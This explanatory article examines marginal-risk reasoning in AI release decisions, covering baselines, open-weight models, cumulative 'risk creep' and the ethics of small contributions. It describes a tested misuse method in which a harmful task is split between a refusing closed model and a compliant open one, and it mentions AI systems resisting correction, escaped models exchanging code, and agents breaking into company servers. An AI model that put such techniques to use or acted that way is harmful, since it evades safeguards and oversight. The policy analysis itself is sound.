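# Marginal-risk reasoning and the gradual lowering of AI release standards

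## What is marginal risk, and how did it become a test for releasing AI models?

Marginal risk is the risk that a new AI model adds to what people can already do without it. AI developers and governments use the idea when deciding whether a model should be published and what protections it needs. Suppose a developer has trained a model about as capable as one that anyone can already download. The developer cannot recall copies of its model after publishing it, but even if it withholds the model, people can still use the existing one to cause harm. The developer has to ask how much risk publication would add, and the answer depends on what it compares publication with.

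OpenAI faced roughly this decision in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b as a free download. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Two Chinese models that anyone could already download, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. So gpt-oss-120b appeared to add little to what people could already download, though it might have added a lot if no other downloadable models had existed. Such decisions come up often because, by the research institute Epoch AI's estimate, downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only six months to a year.

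### Terms and baselines

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output. Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the developer. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users send requests through a website or a programming interface, so it can watch for misuse and cut users off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model and modify it, including by training it further or removing its refusals. Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits and protection of the weights. Several of these stop working once the weights are public.

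Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out a harmful task, compared with other tools. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that uplift studies usually compare a model's help with internet search results. It suggests that comparing the model with other available language models could be more informative for a release decision.

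Absolute risk is the whole risk of a given harm from all sources. Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk in the baseline

A limit on marginal risk has no meaning until someone specifies the baseline, which is the state of the world to which the release is compared. Older industries often limit the level of risk rather than the change in it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Applying that limit does not require knowing how safe the previous aircraft was.

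*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at some past date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. These baselines can differ widely, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose analysts expect 20 successful cyberattacks of a certain kind each year once the new model is out.

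| Baseline | Attacks per year in the baseline | Attacks per year with the release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance (attackers have skilled helpers but no AI model) | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| A past date (attackers have the models of 2023) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| The developer's own previous model | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| A competitor's model, already downloadable | 19 | 20 | 1 |

The model and its absolute risk are the same in every row. A developer willing to accept an increase of two attacks a year would publish the model based on the last comparison but withhold it based on any of the other three.

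*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems and stays fixed, for example at the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it moves whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. A baseline set at the developer's own previous model also moves, though that model need not be the most dangerous one available. A moving baseline lets small increases in risk accumulate, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls "risk creep".

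None of these baselines is simple to measure. Wei, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) that evaluators need stricter and more open methods before comparisons between people and models can be very informative. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) leaves open whether the baseline should include models that competitors have not yet released but probably will. It warns that each company might behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to. The paper also recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute numbers, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

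*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts the calculation from a baseline. Analysts write out a scenario of harm and estimate each of its parameters for a world where nobody uses language models, drawing on historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement. They then work out how much risk language models add. This method suits cyberattacks, which happened long before AI, but it fits badly when the scenario is an AI system escaping human control, because there is no rate from before AI to use as a baseline.

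### The framework of February 2024

The test entered the debate about releasing AI models in early 2024. In 2023, people had argued about whether openly downloadable models endangered the public. Researchers had shown, for example, that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing pandemics. Critics replied that the same information was on the internet. Both statements were true, but the two sides drew opposite conclusions about risk because they hadn't agreed on what to compare the models with.

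Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to supply one. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build on.) The 25 authors came from universities, civil society groups and companies, among them Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. They asked what additional risk open models bring "relative to pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points", and they adapted a six-step procedure from threat modelling in computer security. One of their two worked cases, sexual images that someone has altered to show a real person without consent, illustrates the steps:

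1. *Threat identification.* Analysts name the misuse, how it would happen, and who would do it with what resources. Here the culprits are typically individuals or groups on online platforms.
2. *Existing risk without open models.* People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 of them with earlier techniques.
3. *Existing defences.* Platforms can take the images down, and a nonprofit coordinates removal across several of them.
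4. *Evidence of marginal risk.* Users can adapt an open image model to depict a specific person, non-experts can then operate it easily, and its guardrails are easy to get around.
5. *Ease of defending against new risks.* Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can realistically stop their spread. Action against specially adapted models and against distribution of the images remains possible.
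6. *Uncertainty and assumptions.* Even if future models have robust safeguards, people can go on misusing the ones already released.

The paper concluded that open models pose considerable marginal risk here. It judged the risk low in its other case, the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the paper reported no known evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. This second judgement applied to the models of early 2024, and it holds only as long as defenders keep better access to the best tools and more capable models don't upset the balance between attack and defence.

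As the two cases also show, "marginal" risk means additional risk, as in economics, and it can be large or small. Some readers thought the authors were calling the risk low, but the authors replied that they were only comparing it with the risk from closed models and from other technology such as the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, each covering a different type of harm, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons. Six of the seven were incomplete. All of them identified a threat, at least in part, but four offered no evidence of marginal risk, and each of those four had also skipped either the existing risk or the existing defences. For example, a study might show that a model can write a convincing fraudulent email without examining whether spam filters would catch it as they catch those that people write. Kapoor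 and colleagues cautioned that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. Such a study cannot, on its own, show whether open models have made society less safe.

They said plainly that their framework was not a complete method for deciding on releases, because it has no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefit, or to count what the world loses when a developer withholds a model. It covers known kinds of misuse but leaves out risks that nobody has yet thought of. It also excludes scenarios in which AI systems seize control, which they called speculative. Later users of the test have sometimes overlooked these limits.

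### The NTIA report of July 2024

Five months later the test appeared in US government policy, in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had assigned a report on open-weight models to the Department of Commerce, which includes NTIA. The agency received 332 public comments, and commenters generally agreed that it should look at marginal risk. The supporters it cited ranged from Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Some were already drawing conclusions from the test. GitHub, for example, wrote that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions.

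NTIA used a narrow version of the test. A risk counted as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater for models with widely available weights than for comparable closed models.
- It is greater for these powerful models than for smaller AI models and for non-AI technologies such as search engines.
- It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those that developers have already released.

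The first condition excludes any danger that open and closed models share equally, however large. The third makes past releases part of the baseline. NTIA reasoned that a restriction can do little about weights already in circulation, so it makes sense to ask what the next model would change.

NTIA wrote that the test should keep regulators from treating open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it added that this "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" merely because equally unsafe systems exist, and that both kinds of model need management. Later uses of the argument tend to omit this caveat.

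NTIA found too little evidence to establish either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended no restriction "at this time" and a monitoring programme in which the government would collect and evaluate evidence, and act if risks grew. The existing practice of free publication therefore continued by default. NTIA recognised that, because most research examines models that are already public, proof of a danger might arrive only after developers had built or released the models that pose it.

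The evidence behind the recommendation is also dated. In July 2024 the agency wrote that no current model gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Thirteen months later, the best models, some of them downloadable, scored close to OpenAI's estimate for human experts on a test. Test scores are weaker evidence than measured uplift, but these scores are enough to make the 2024 statement a poor guide to later models.

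### Why the test appealed

Marginal risk appealed largely because it seemed easier to assess than absolute risk. Nobody has good statistics on catastrophes that AI has made possible, because such events are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Williams and colleagues argue that a comparison can still be meaningful when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. They call the general approach sensible, though they criticise the use of competitors' models as the baseline. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to everyday uses of AI. An organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system often cannot find out how accurate either one is, because the true outcomes may be unknowable, slow to arrive or expensive to collect. The paper therefore proposes assessing the new system against the old one.

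This advantage is limited. Evaluators can give two models the same test and subtract the scores without knowing how often anyone attempts an attack, but they need the missing statistics to convert the difference in scores into a difference in harm. NTIA itself called quantifying marginal risks "extremely difficult", even for someone who could forecast model performance perfectly.

The other attraction of the marginal-risk test was proportionality. A ban on releasing a model should achieve something, but it may prevent little harm and sacrifice a good deal if people can already download an equivalent. Kapoor and colleagues listed several benefits of open models, including wider participation in research, more competition among the firms that build on them, and outside scrutiny of how they work. A developer that withholds a near-duplicate gives up some of these benefits and, on the marginal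 view, gains almost no safety.

By 2026 the test had spread well beyond open-weight models. Ziosi and colleagues report that many organisations increasingly rely on marginal risk but use different baselines. Several leading developers have written comparisons with competitors' models into their safety policies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers compare every open-weight release with existing tools and closed models, but finds that most current evaluations still do not do so systematically.

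## When is it true that one more release adds little risk?

A developer that defends a release by pointing to models people can already download is making an argument with three premises:

1. The capability is already public.
2. Another release with the same capability therefore adds little risk.
3. A developer may release a model that adds little risk.

Evaluators can check whether a capability is public by testing available models. Showing that another release adds little risk is harder, because the added risk depends on who would use the new model and how. Evaluators can't determine by testing whether a small added risk is acceptable, since that is a moral question.

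A capability is public in the relevant sense only if a misuser can get it without the safeguards. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary defending open models, notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than closed models such as GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. But a closed model is of little use to someone whom OpenAI would turn away. The relevant comparison for gpt-oss is with the downloadable models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

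Developers can also misjudge what other models can do. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer may struggle to assess even its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A competitor's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on a different kind of test. With open-weight models, a developer can at least run the same tests it uses on its own model.

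### The case for releasing

If the capability really is public, the argument works best for a determined misuser, who will look for the most useful model available and learn to run it. If one developer withholds its model, this person will download an equivalent from another. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, gives the supporters' slogan as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". On this view, withholding a model mainly deprives people who would have done no harm with it.

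AI Frontiers describes what those people would lose. Auditors can examine an open model for hidden faults before anyone relies on it. Specialists can adapt it to their own field. By August 2025, developers had shared over 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. A small business can run the model on its own computers without sending private data to the company that trained it.

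Much of the American technology industry made a similar case in July 2026. It was prompted by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Trump administration was considering action against open models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, but Anthropic had not.

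The signatories argued that open models widen access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Their main security argument was that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and respond to attacks. They acknowledged that a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They did not claim that the next open model would add little risk. They opposed a ban on open weights in general, so their letter supports the marginal-risk argument only by describing the drawbacks of restrictions.

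Defenders sometimes need open models. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face staff tried to investigate with advanced closed models such as Claude Opus, but the models' guardrails blocked the work because it resembled an attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the staff turned to open-weight models instead.

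Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the letter on 27 July. He denied ever wanting a ban and agreed with the signatories about access and competition, but he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology a capable model might let someone produce a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years even with an effort like the American Covid vaccine programme. His position and the letter's are partly compatible, because the balance between attack and defence can differ between fields. Vaccinating a population takes longer than repairing a software flaw, which a company can often do within days.

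The defenders can also point to protections outside the model. AI Frontiers lists banks that block suspicious payments, platforms that moderate content, security firms that repair vulnerabilities, and suppliers that control fertiliser or synthetic DNA. These measures work the same way whichever model someone misuses, and society needs them anyway because of the models already in circulation. One more release does not disable them, though it can increase the number of attempts they must stop.

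If a new model is so similar to an existing one that it gives misusers almost nothing new, it also gives researchers and defenders almost nothing new, since they can download the existing one too. Supporters of release seldom mention this. Some benefits remain, since a second supplier can lower prices and an American hospital might trust an American model more than a Chinese one. But a developer that counts only the additional risk of a release must also count only its additional benefits, not the full benefits of open models.

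The AI Frontiers commentary argues for open models at the frontier, where no equivalent model is public and the three-premise argument doesn't apply. It relies instead on the claim that even the best models of August 2025 gave people who misused them only "negligible advantages". By the following summer, AI agents had broken into a real company's servers, which made that claim much harder to defend for hacking.

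### Three conditions for misuse

Williams and colleagues examined the case of a developer that weakens its safeguards because a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. Their reasoning also covers a developer that publishes a match for a model already public. They list three conditions that must hold if the total risk of misuse is to stay the same:

- *Awareness.* Misusers already know about the existing risky model.
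- *Low switching costs.* They can start using that model with little trouble.
- *No complementarities.* They gain nothing from using the two models together.

They consider awareness and low switching costs questionable and the absence of complementarities unlikely. They also say the list may be incomplete.

People aren't always aware of a model's dangerous capabilities. Williams and colleagues describe a terrorist who doesn't know which model would help most with a biological weapon and so uses a famous but less capable one. If the developer of the famous model weakens its safeguards, the terrorist becomes more likely to succeed, even though a more capable model was already available.

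Some models are harder to switch to because they are harder to run. A large open-weight model may need expensive hardware and some technical skill, while a closed one needs only an account. Suppose 100 people want to commit a certain kind of fraud, and an existing open model would help any of them, but only 70 know about it and can get it to work. A well-known company then publishes an equally capable model with a simple installer, and 15 of the other 30 start using it. The best capability available to the public has not changed, but the number of would-be fraudsters with a working model has risen from 70 to 85.

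Awareness of alternatives and the effort of switching to them matter least for determined misusers, who by definition search widely and put up with inconvenience, and more for people who act on impulse or have little skill. So a developer that relies on the marginal-risk argument needs to know which group causes most of the particular harm. For a sophisticated attack on a power grid it is probably the determined misusers, but for sexual images of a classmate it may well be the casual ones.

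Complementarities are different, because a determined misuser would take the trouble to combine models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested how much this could achieve. They observed that many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is innocent in itself and an easy part that is harmful. A capable closed model will do the difficult part because the request isn't suspicious. It would refuse the harmful part, but a weaker open model will do that. Neither model has to malfunction, and the misuser doesn't have to trick the closed one into ignoring its safeguards.

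Their main experiment used 300 tasks, each of which was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The tasks came from 100 programming problems, with three possible flaws for each. They paired three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 with five open models, and GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. They also had single models attempt the whole task, both in one step and in two, to check that any improvement came from combining models and not from dividing up the work. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of the closed models, never succeeded alone because it nearly always refused.

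| Open model | Success alone (better of the two methods) | Success combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

The gain was very large for Llama 2 70B and modest for Mixtral. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in other tasks. For scripts that break into computers, the best pair of models succeeded in 22% of 130 tasks, compared with 11% for the best single model. For realistic explicit images of people in improbable settings, a pair of image models succeeded 30% of the time, while neither succeeded more than 2% of the time alone.

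These percentages do not measure the chance of a real attack. A language model wrote the coding tasks and another marked the answers, and the models date from 2024. Jones and colleagues did not try every known way around the closed models' refusals, so a skilled misuser might have done better with a single model than their figures suggest.

The study nonetheless shows a problem with measuring marginal risk one model at a time. Suppose Llama 2 13B were already public and an evaluator were assessing the release of Llama 2 70B. The larger model raises the success rate by 3 percentage points when tested alone, but by 39 when tested alongside Claude 3 Opus, which misusers could also reach. Comparing only the two open models would miss nearly all of that increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should keep testing a model after its release, since every new model creates new combinations.

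The study is weaker evidence about near-duplicates. It pairs a capable model that refuses with a weaker one that complies, whereas Williams and colleagues were concerned with two equally capable models with weak safeguards. As Jones and colleagues note, a misuser gains from having several models only if the models have different strengths. A new release that is equivalent to an existing one therefore creates few useful new combinations. But two models can get the same overall score on a test and still be good at different things, so a developer has to compare them skill by skill before calling them equivalent.

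### Accidents and the number of users

Some harm comes from people who never meant to misuse anything. A chatbot may give bad medical advice, encourage a user's delusions or help someone plan a suicide. The person harmed did not go looking for the most dangerous model available and was simply using whichever product was at hand. The existence of a risky model elsewhere does nothing to harm people who don't use it, so the total depends on exposure:

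expected harm = number of users × rate of harm per user

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model with weak safeguards seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. It has 10 million users, so about 100 people come to harm. Another developer now releases an equally risky model and attracts 5 million users. What happens to the total depends on where they come from:

- If they had not used a chatbot before, the new model harms 50 people and adds all of them to the total.
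- If they leave the existing risky model, the total stays at 100.
- If they leave a safer model that harmed one user in a million, about 5 of them would have come to harm anyway, so the release adds 45.

A further release leaves accident risk unchanged only if the new model draws its users from models that are at least as risky. To show this, a developer would need to predict where its users will come from, which capability tests don't measure. Harm grows fastest when a release attracts people who don't yet use AI, and most developers hope to attract them. Williams and colleagues suggest that wider effects on institutions and incentives may also grow with each additional deployment.

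### Loss of control

With loss of control, the danger comes from the AI system itself, which might act against its developer's intentions and resist correction. Williams and colleagues think total risk is even less likely to stay the same after another release in this case. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, they say, a second model like it could double the probability.

The calculation starts from the chance that nothing goes wrong. If each of *n* models has a probability *p* of failing, and the failures are independent, then

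chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, the chance is 1% for one model, 1.99% for two and about 18.2% for twenty. The twentieth model adds about 0.83 percentage points, nearly as much as the first, so a developer could not excuse the twentieth release by pointing to the nineteen before it.

In reality, failures would not be independent, because developers use similar data and training methods, so their models may have the same flaws. The table shows how shared flaws change the result. In the middle column, each model has a 0.5% chance of failing from a flaw that all the models share and a 0.5% chance of failing from a flaw of its own.

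| Number of models | Independent flaws | Half shared, half independent | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 1.49% | 1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 10.0% | 1% |

If all the risk comes from a shared flaw, further releases do not make a failure any more likely. But if the flaw causes a failure, all twenty models fail at once. The average number of failures is about 0.2 in every column of the bottom row, but sharing a flaw makes failures rarer and larger. A simultaneous failure could be much worse than twenty separate ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code.

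The formula also shows that an extra model can add little risk because the total is already high. Suppose each model had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The first would add 50 percentage points, the second 25 and the fifth only about 3, but by then the total would be close to 97%. The fifth developer could truthfully call its marginal risk small. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a small marginal risk is compatible with almost any total risk, including one that no one would choose.

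### Is a small increase acceptable?

Suppose a developer has checked all of this and found that its release would add very little risk. Astral Codex Ten makes a practical case for tolerating such small increases, because they give warning. AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, so the first attacks with AI help would probably kill few people, and governments would then act. Campaigning for a ban before anything has happened would use up political goodwill and fail anyway. The blog acknowledges that there might be no attacks between the small improvement and the large one, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast, but argues that AI will more likely make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. It makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it could succeed.

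This reasoning assumes that governments can respond in time. After a first attack, they could stop the next release, but they could not recall the weights that made the attack possible. The attack is therefore a useful warning only if the models already released could not be used for much worse ones.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the moral question behind marginal-risk reasoning in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He distinguished two excuses that people often confuse. One is that my contribution is too small to matter. The other is that it changes nothing, because someone else will do the same thing if I don't.

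Glover answered the first excuse by imagining a village where 100 people are sitting down to lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. In the first week, 100 armed bandits arrive and each steals one villager's lunch. They later feel guilty, so the next week each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it. If a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each has caused a hundredth of it. He called this the principle of divisibility.

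Glover applied the principle only where small contributions add up. In a power shortage, each heater that someone leaves on makes the cut slightly longer. In an election, however, one more vote for a candidate who has already won does not affect the result, because victory is all or nothing. Accidents with AI models resemble the power shortage, since each additional user adds to the expected harm. Misuse by a determined expert is closer to the election, because once one suitable model is public, a true duplicate may give that expert nothing new. The principle counts against a developer whose small contributions add to a total, a case the next section examines, but the developer of a true duplicate still has the other excuse.

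Glover's example of that excuse is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but correctly says that someone else will take the job. Glover observed that a hired killer or a concentration camp guard could say the same. He rejected the usual reply, which is to ask what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that a fair version of the question has to include all the relevant facts, including that someone equally qualified is waiting to accept the job. Asking about everyone in that position then gives the same answer as asking about one person.

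Glover preferred to look for consequences that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who refuses can do more useful work elsewhere, while one who accepts makes weapons research more respectable among colleagues. An act can also lead others to do the same, as when selling a currency lowers confidence in it and so prompts more people to sell. Glover admitted that such effects will not always be enough to condemn the act. An obscure scientist with a family to feed might influence nobody, whereas a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A leading AI developer is more like Russell, since competitors, customers and legislators watch what it does. Its decision to publish a model could influence later decisions even if the model gave misusers nothing new.

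Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, describes Glover as defending the view that an act which truly makes no difference is not wrong. Derek Parfit rejected that view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his best-known example, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, and together they cause agony. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms no one. On this account, several developers that publish dangerous models at about the same time cannot each excuse themselves by pointing to the others.

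Timing limits how far Parfit's argument applies to AI releases. If all the torturers stopped, the pain would stop, but when a developer publishes a duplicate a year after the original, nobody can reverse the earlier release. The argument is stronger against developers that justify a release by predicting that a competitor will soon publish something similar. They could still all hold back, and the prediction may come true only because each of them acts on it.

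The Pomona notes raise another objection, based on fairness. Glover distinguished between ceasing to help push a car, which makes the work harder for the others, and not voting, which burdens nobody. The notes reply that failing to do one's part can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. By this reasoning, it would be unfair for an AI developer to publish while comparable developers hold back and accept the disadvantage. The objection is weaker once most of those developers have stopped holding back.

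Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause the fatal disease. Each mine's owner could argue that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, since exposure at the other mines was enough. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI developers could face similar claims when several models contribute to the same injury, but they leave a full legal analysis to others.

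The AI researcher David Scott Krueger, who writes the blog *The Real AI*, compares the developer to a pathogen laboratory whose security is so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. If its staff learned that another laboratory was just as careless, hardly anyone would think this made their own conduct acceptable.

The comparison is persuasive, but partly because the risks from the two laboratories add up. Over a year, one laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic, and two together have about a 21% chance. The second laboratory therefore adds a large risk, as would a second AI model if each might escape control. A closer parallel to the misuse of a public capability would be a laboratory that reprints a genetic sequence others have already published. That laboratory would have a much better case for saying that it adds little risk. Williams and colleagues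 note that, in biosecurity, people do sometimes treat the added risk as fairly low when several laboratories already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI developers.

Developers can reasonably answer all of these objections by saying that they control only their own contribution. A company that withholds its model does not remove a competitor's from the internet, and it may spend a great deal on safeguards without making the world noticeably safer. This is a serious point when one company is deciding alone about a true duplicate, but it is a much weaker basis for public policy, because a government can change the rules for all developers. In his reply to the industry letter, Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He adds that the tests would have to be global to work, so China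 would have to take part.

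## How can small increases add up to a large total?

Even a release that adds little risk raises the baseline for the next one, because later developers compare their models with a world that already includes the released model. If each developer accepts a small increase over the current baseline, total risk can rise a lot without anyone having approved the total.

The process has four steps, which then repeat:

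1. A developer estimates the risk of a given harm with the models already available.
2. It estimates what the risk would be if it also released its own model.
3. It releases the model if the difference is within its per-release tolerance, the largest increase that one release may cause.
4. The new model becomes part of the baseline for whoever releases next.

None of these steps requires anyone to add up the increases since the process began.

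### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk. Suppose that at the start of January the chance of a certain kind of attack is 1% a year. Five developers each make four releases during the year, and each accepts an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points per release. If every release uses its full tolerance, the series runs as follows:

| Release | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Increase over the baseline | Increase since January |
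|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2nd | 1.5% | 2% | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| 10th | 5.5% | 6% | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| 20th | 10.5% | 11% | 0.5 points | 10 points |

All 20 releases pass, and the yearly risk ends at 11%. If it stayed there, the chance of at least one attack over the next ten years would be about 69%, compared with just under 10% at the original yearly risk of 1%.

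Each developer has added two percentage points over the year. Each can produce four accurate assessments showing increases within its own limit, but nobody has decided that 11% is acceptable.

The release standard has also fallen, although every developer applied the same tolerance all year. Suppose the risk rises because each model is more capable than the last. The twentieth model passes in December, but if it had come out in January, it would have raised the risk from 1% to 11% in one step, an increase of twenty times the tolerance.

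The example shows the worst case that the rule allows. More generally,

risk at the end = risk at the start + number of releases × average increase per release

If the average release uses half its tolerance, the year ends at 6%. If only one developer is active and its four releases use the full tolerance, the year ends at 3%.

### Absolute and relative tolerances

A developer might instead state its tolerance as a share of the baseline. With a baseline of 1% and a relative tolerance of 5%, the first release may add only 0.05 percentage points. If each of twenty releases in a year raises the current risk by 5%, the risk grows by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, and ends the year at about 2.65%.

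The risk compounds in the strict sense, like interest on a debt, only in this second case. Each permitted increase is a share of a baseline that includes all the earlier increases, so the increases grow. The twentieth release may add about 0.13 points, two and a half times as much as the first. Under an absolute tolerance, every release may add the same amount.

A relative tolerance looks much stricter in the first year, but it does not stay that way:

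| Releases so far | Risk with a tolerance of 0.5 points | Risk with a tolerance of 5% of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | 2.65% |
| 40 | 21% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 31% | 18.7% |
| 80 | 41% | 49.6% |

The relative rule overtakes the absolute one at the 75th release, late in the fourth year. It permits the largest increases when the risk is already high, which is when most people would want the smallest.

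### Smaller steps, taken more often

Halving the tolerance seems like an obvious precaution. But if developers respond by releasing twice as often, 40 releases that each add 0.25 points take the risk to the same 11%. The reason is clear if *R*₀ stands for the risk at the start and *R*ₙ for the risk after the *n*th release:

(*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + … + (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) = *R*ₙ − *R*₀

The levels in between cancel out, so the total increase depends only on where the series starts and ends, not on the number of steps. Under a relative tolerance, the result is almost the same. Forty steps of 2.5% multiply the risk by about 2.69, slightly more than 20 steps of 5% do.

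Krueger, who compared AI developers to careless pathogen laboratories, objects that a developer can reduce the marginal risk of every release by moving at the same pace in smaller steps. A model that would add one percentage point of risk fails the test, but two successive versions that add half a point each both pass, and the total increase is the same. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, because software companies have commercial reasons to update their products often. Krueger adds that risk rises faster when there are more developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, it rises by about 10%.

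A per-release tolerance therefore limits how much risk each release can add, but not how quickly the total rises. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that limits in other industries usually cover a period or amount of activity, such as a flight-hour in aviation or a reactor-year in nuclear power. It adds that the less a limit covers, the stricter it should be, because it governs a smaller part of the whole risk. American regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. By the same reasoning, the more AI releases there are, the stricter the limit on each should be. For 20 releases to add no more than 0.5 points in total, each could add only 0.025 points on average.

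Some increases come from changes that nobody counts as a release, such as training an existing model further, connecting it to new tools or offering it to more people. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers retest the affected parts after any material change of this kind rather than rely on earlier assessments. Developers still have to decide which changes are material, and changes that each seem too minor to test can add up in the same way as releases.

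### Who has described the problem

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, recognises the problem. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses "risk creep" to describe a series of models that each stay below the threshold for a significant new risk but together increase risk significantly. The Forum says the small increases "compound", though if the tolerated increase is a fixed amount rather than a percentage, they only need to add up.

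The Forum left the choice of baseline open. It warned that a baseline fixed at a past date could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that developers might be unable to keep to one without common standards. It also pointed out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if laboratory equipment became cheaper and made biological attacks easier, anyone who simply compared the risk with its 2023 level would wrongly attribute the increase to the next AI model.

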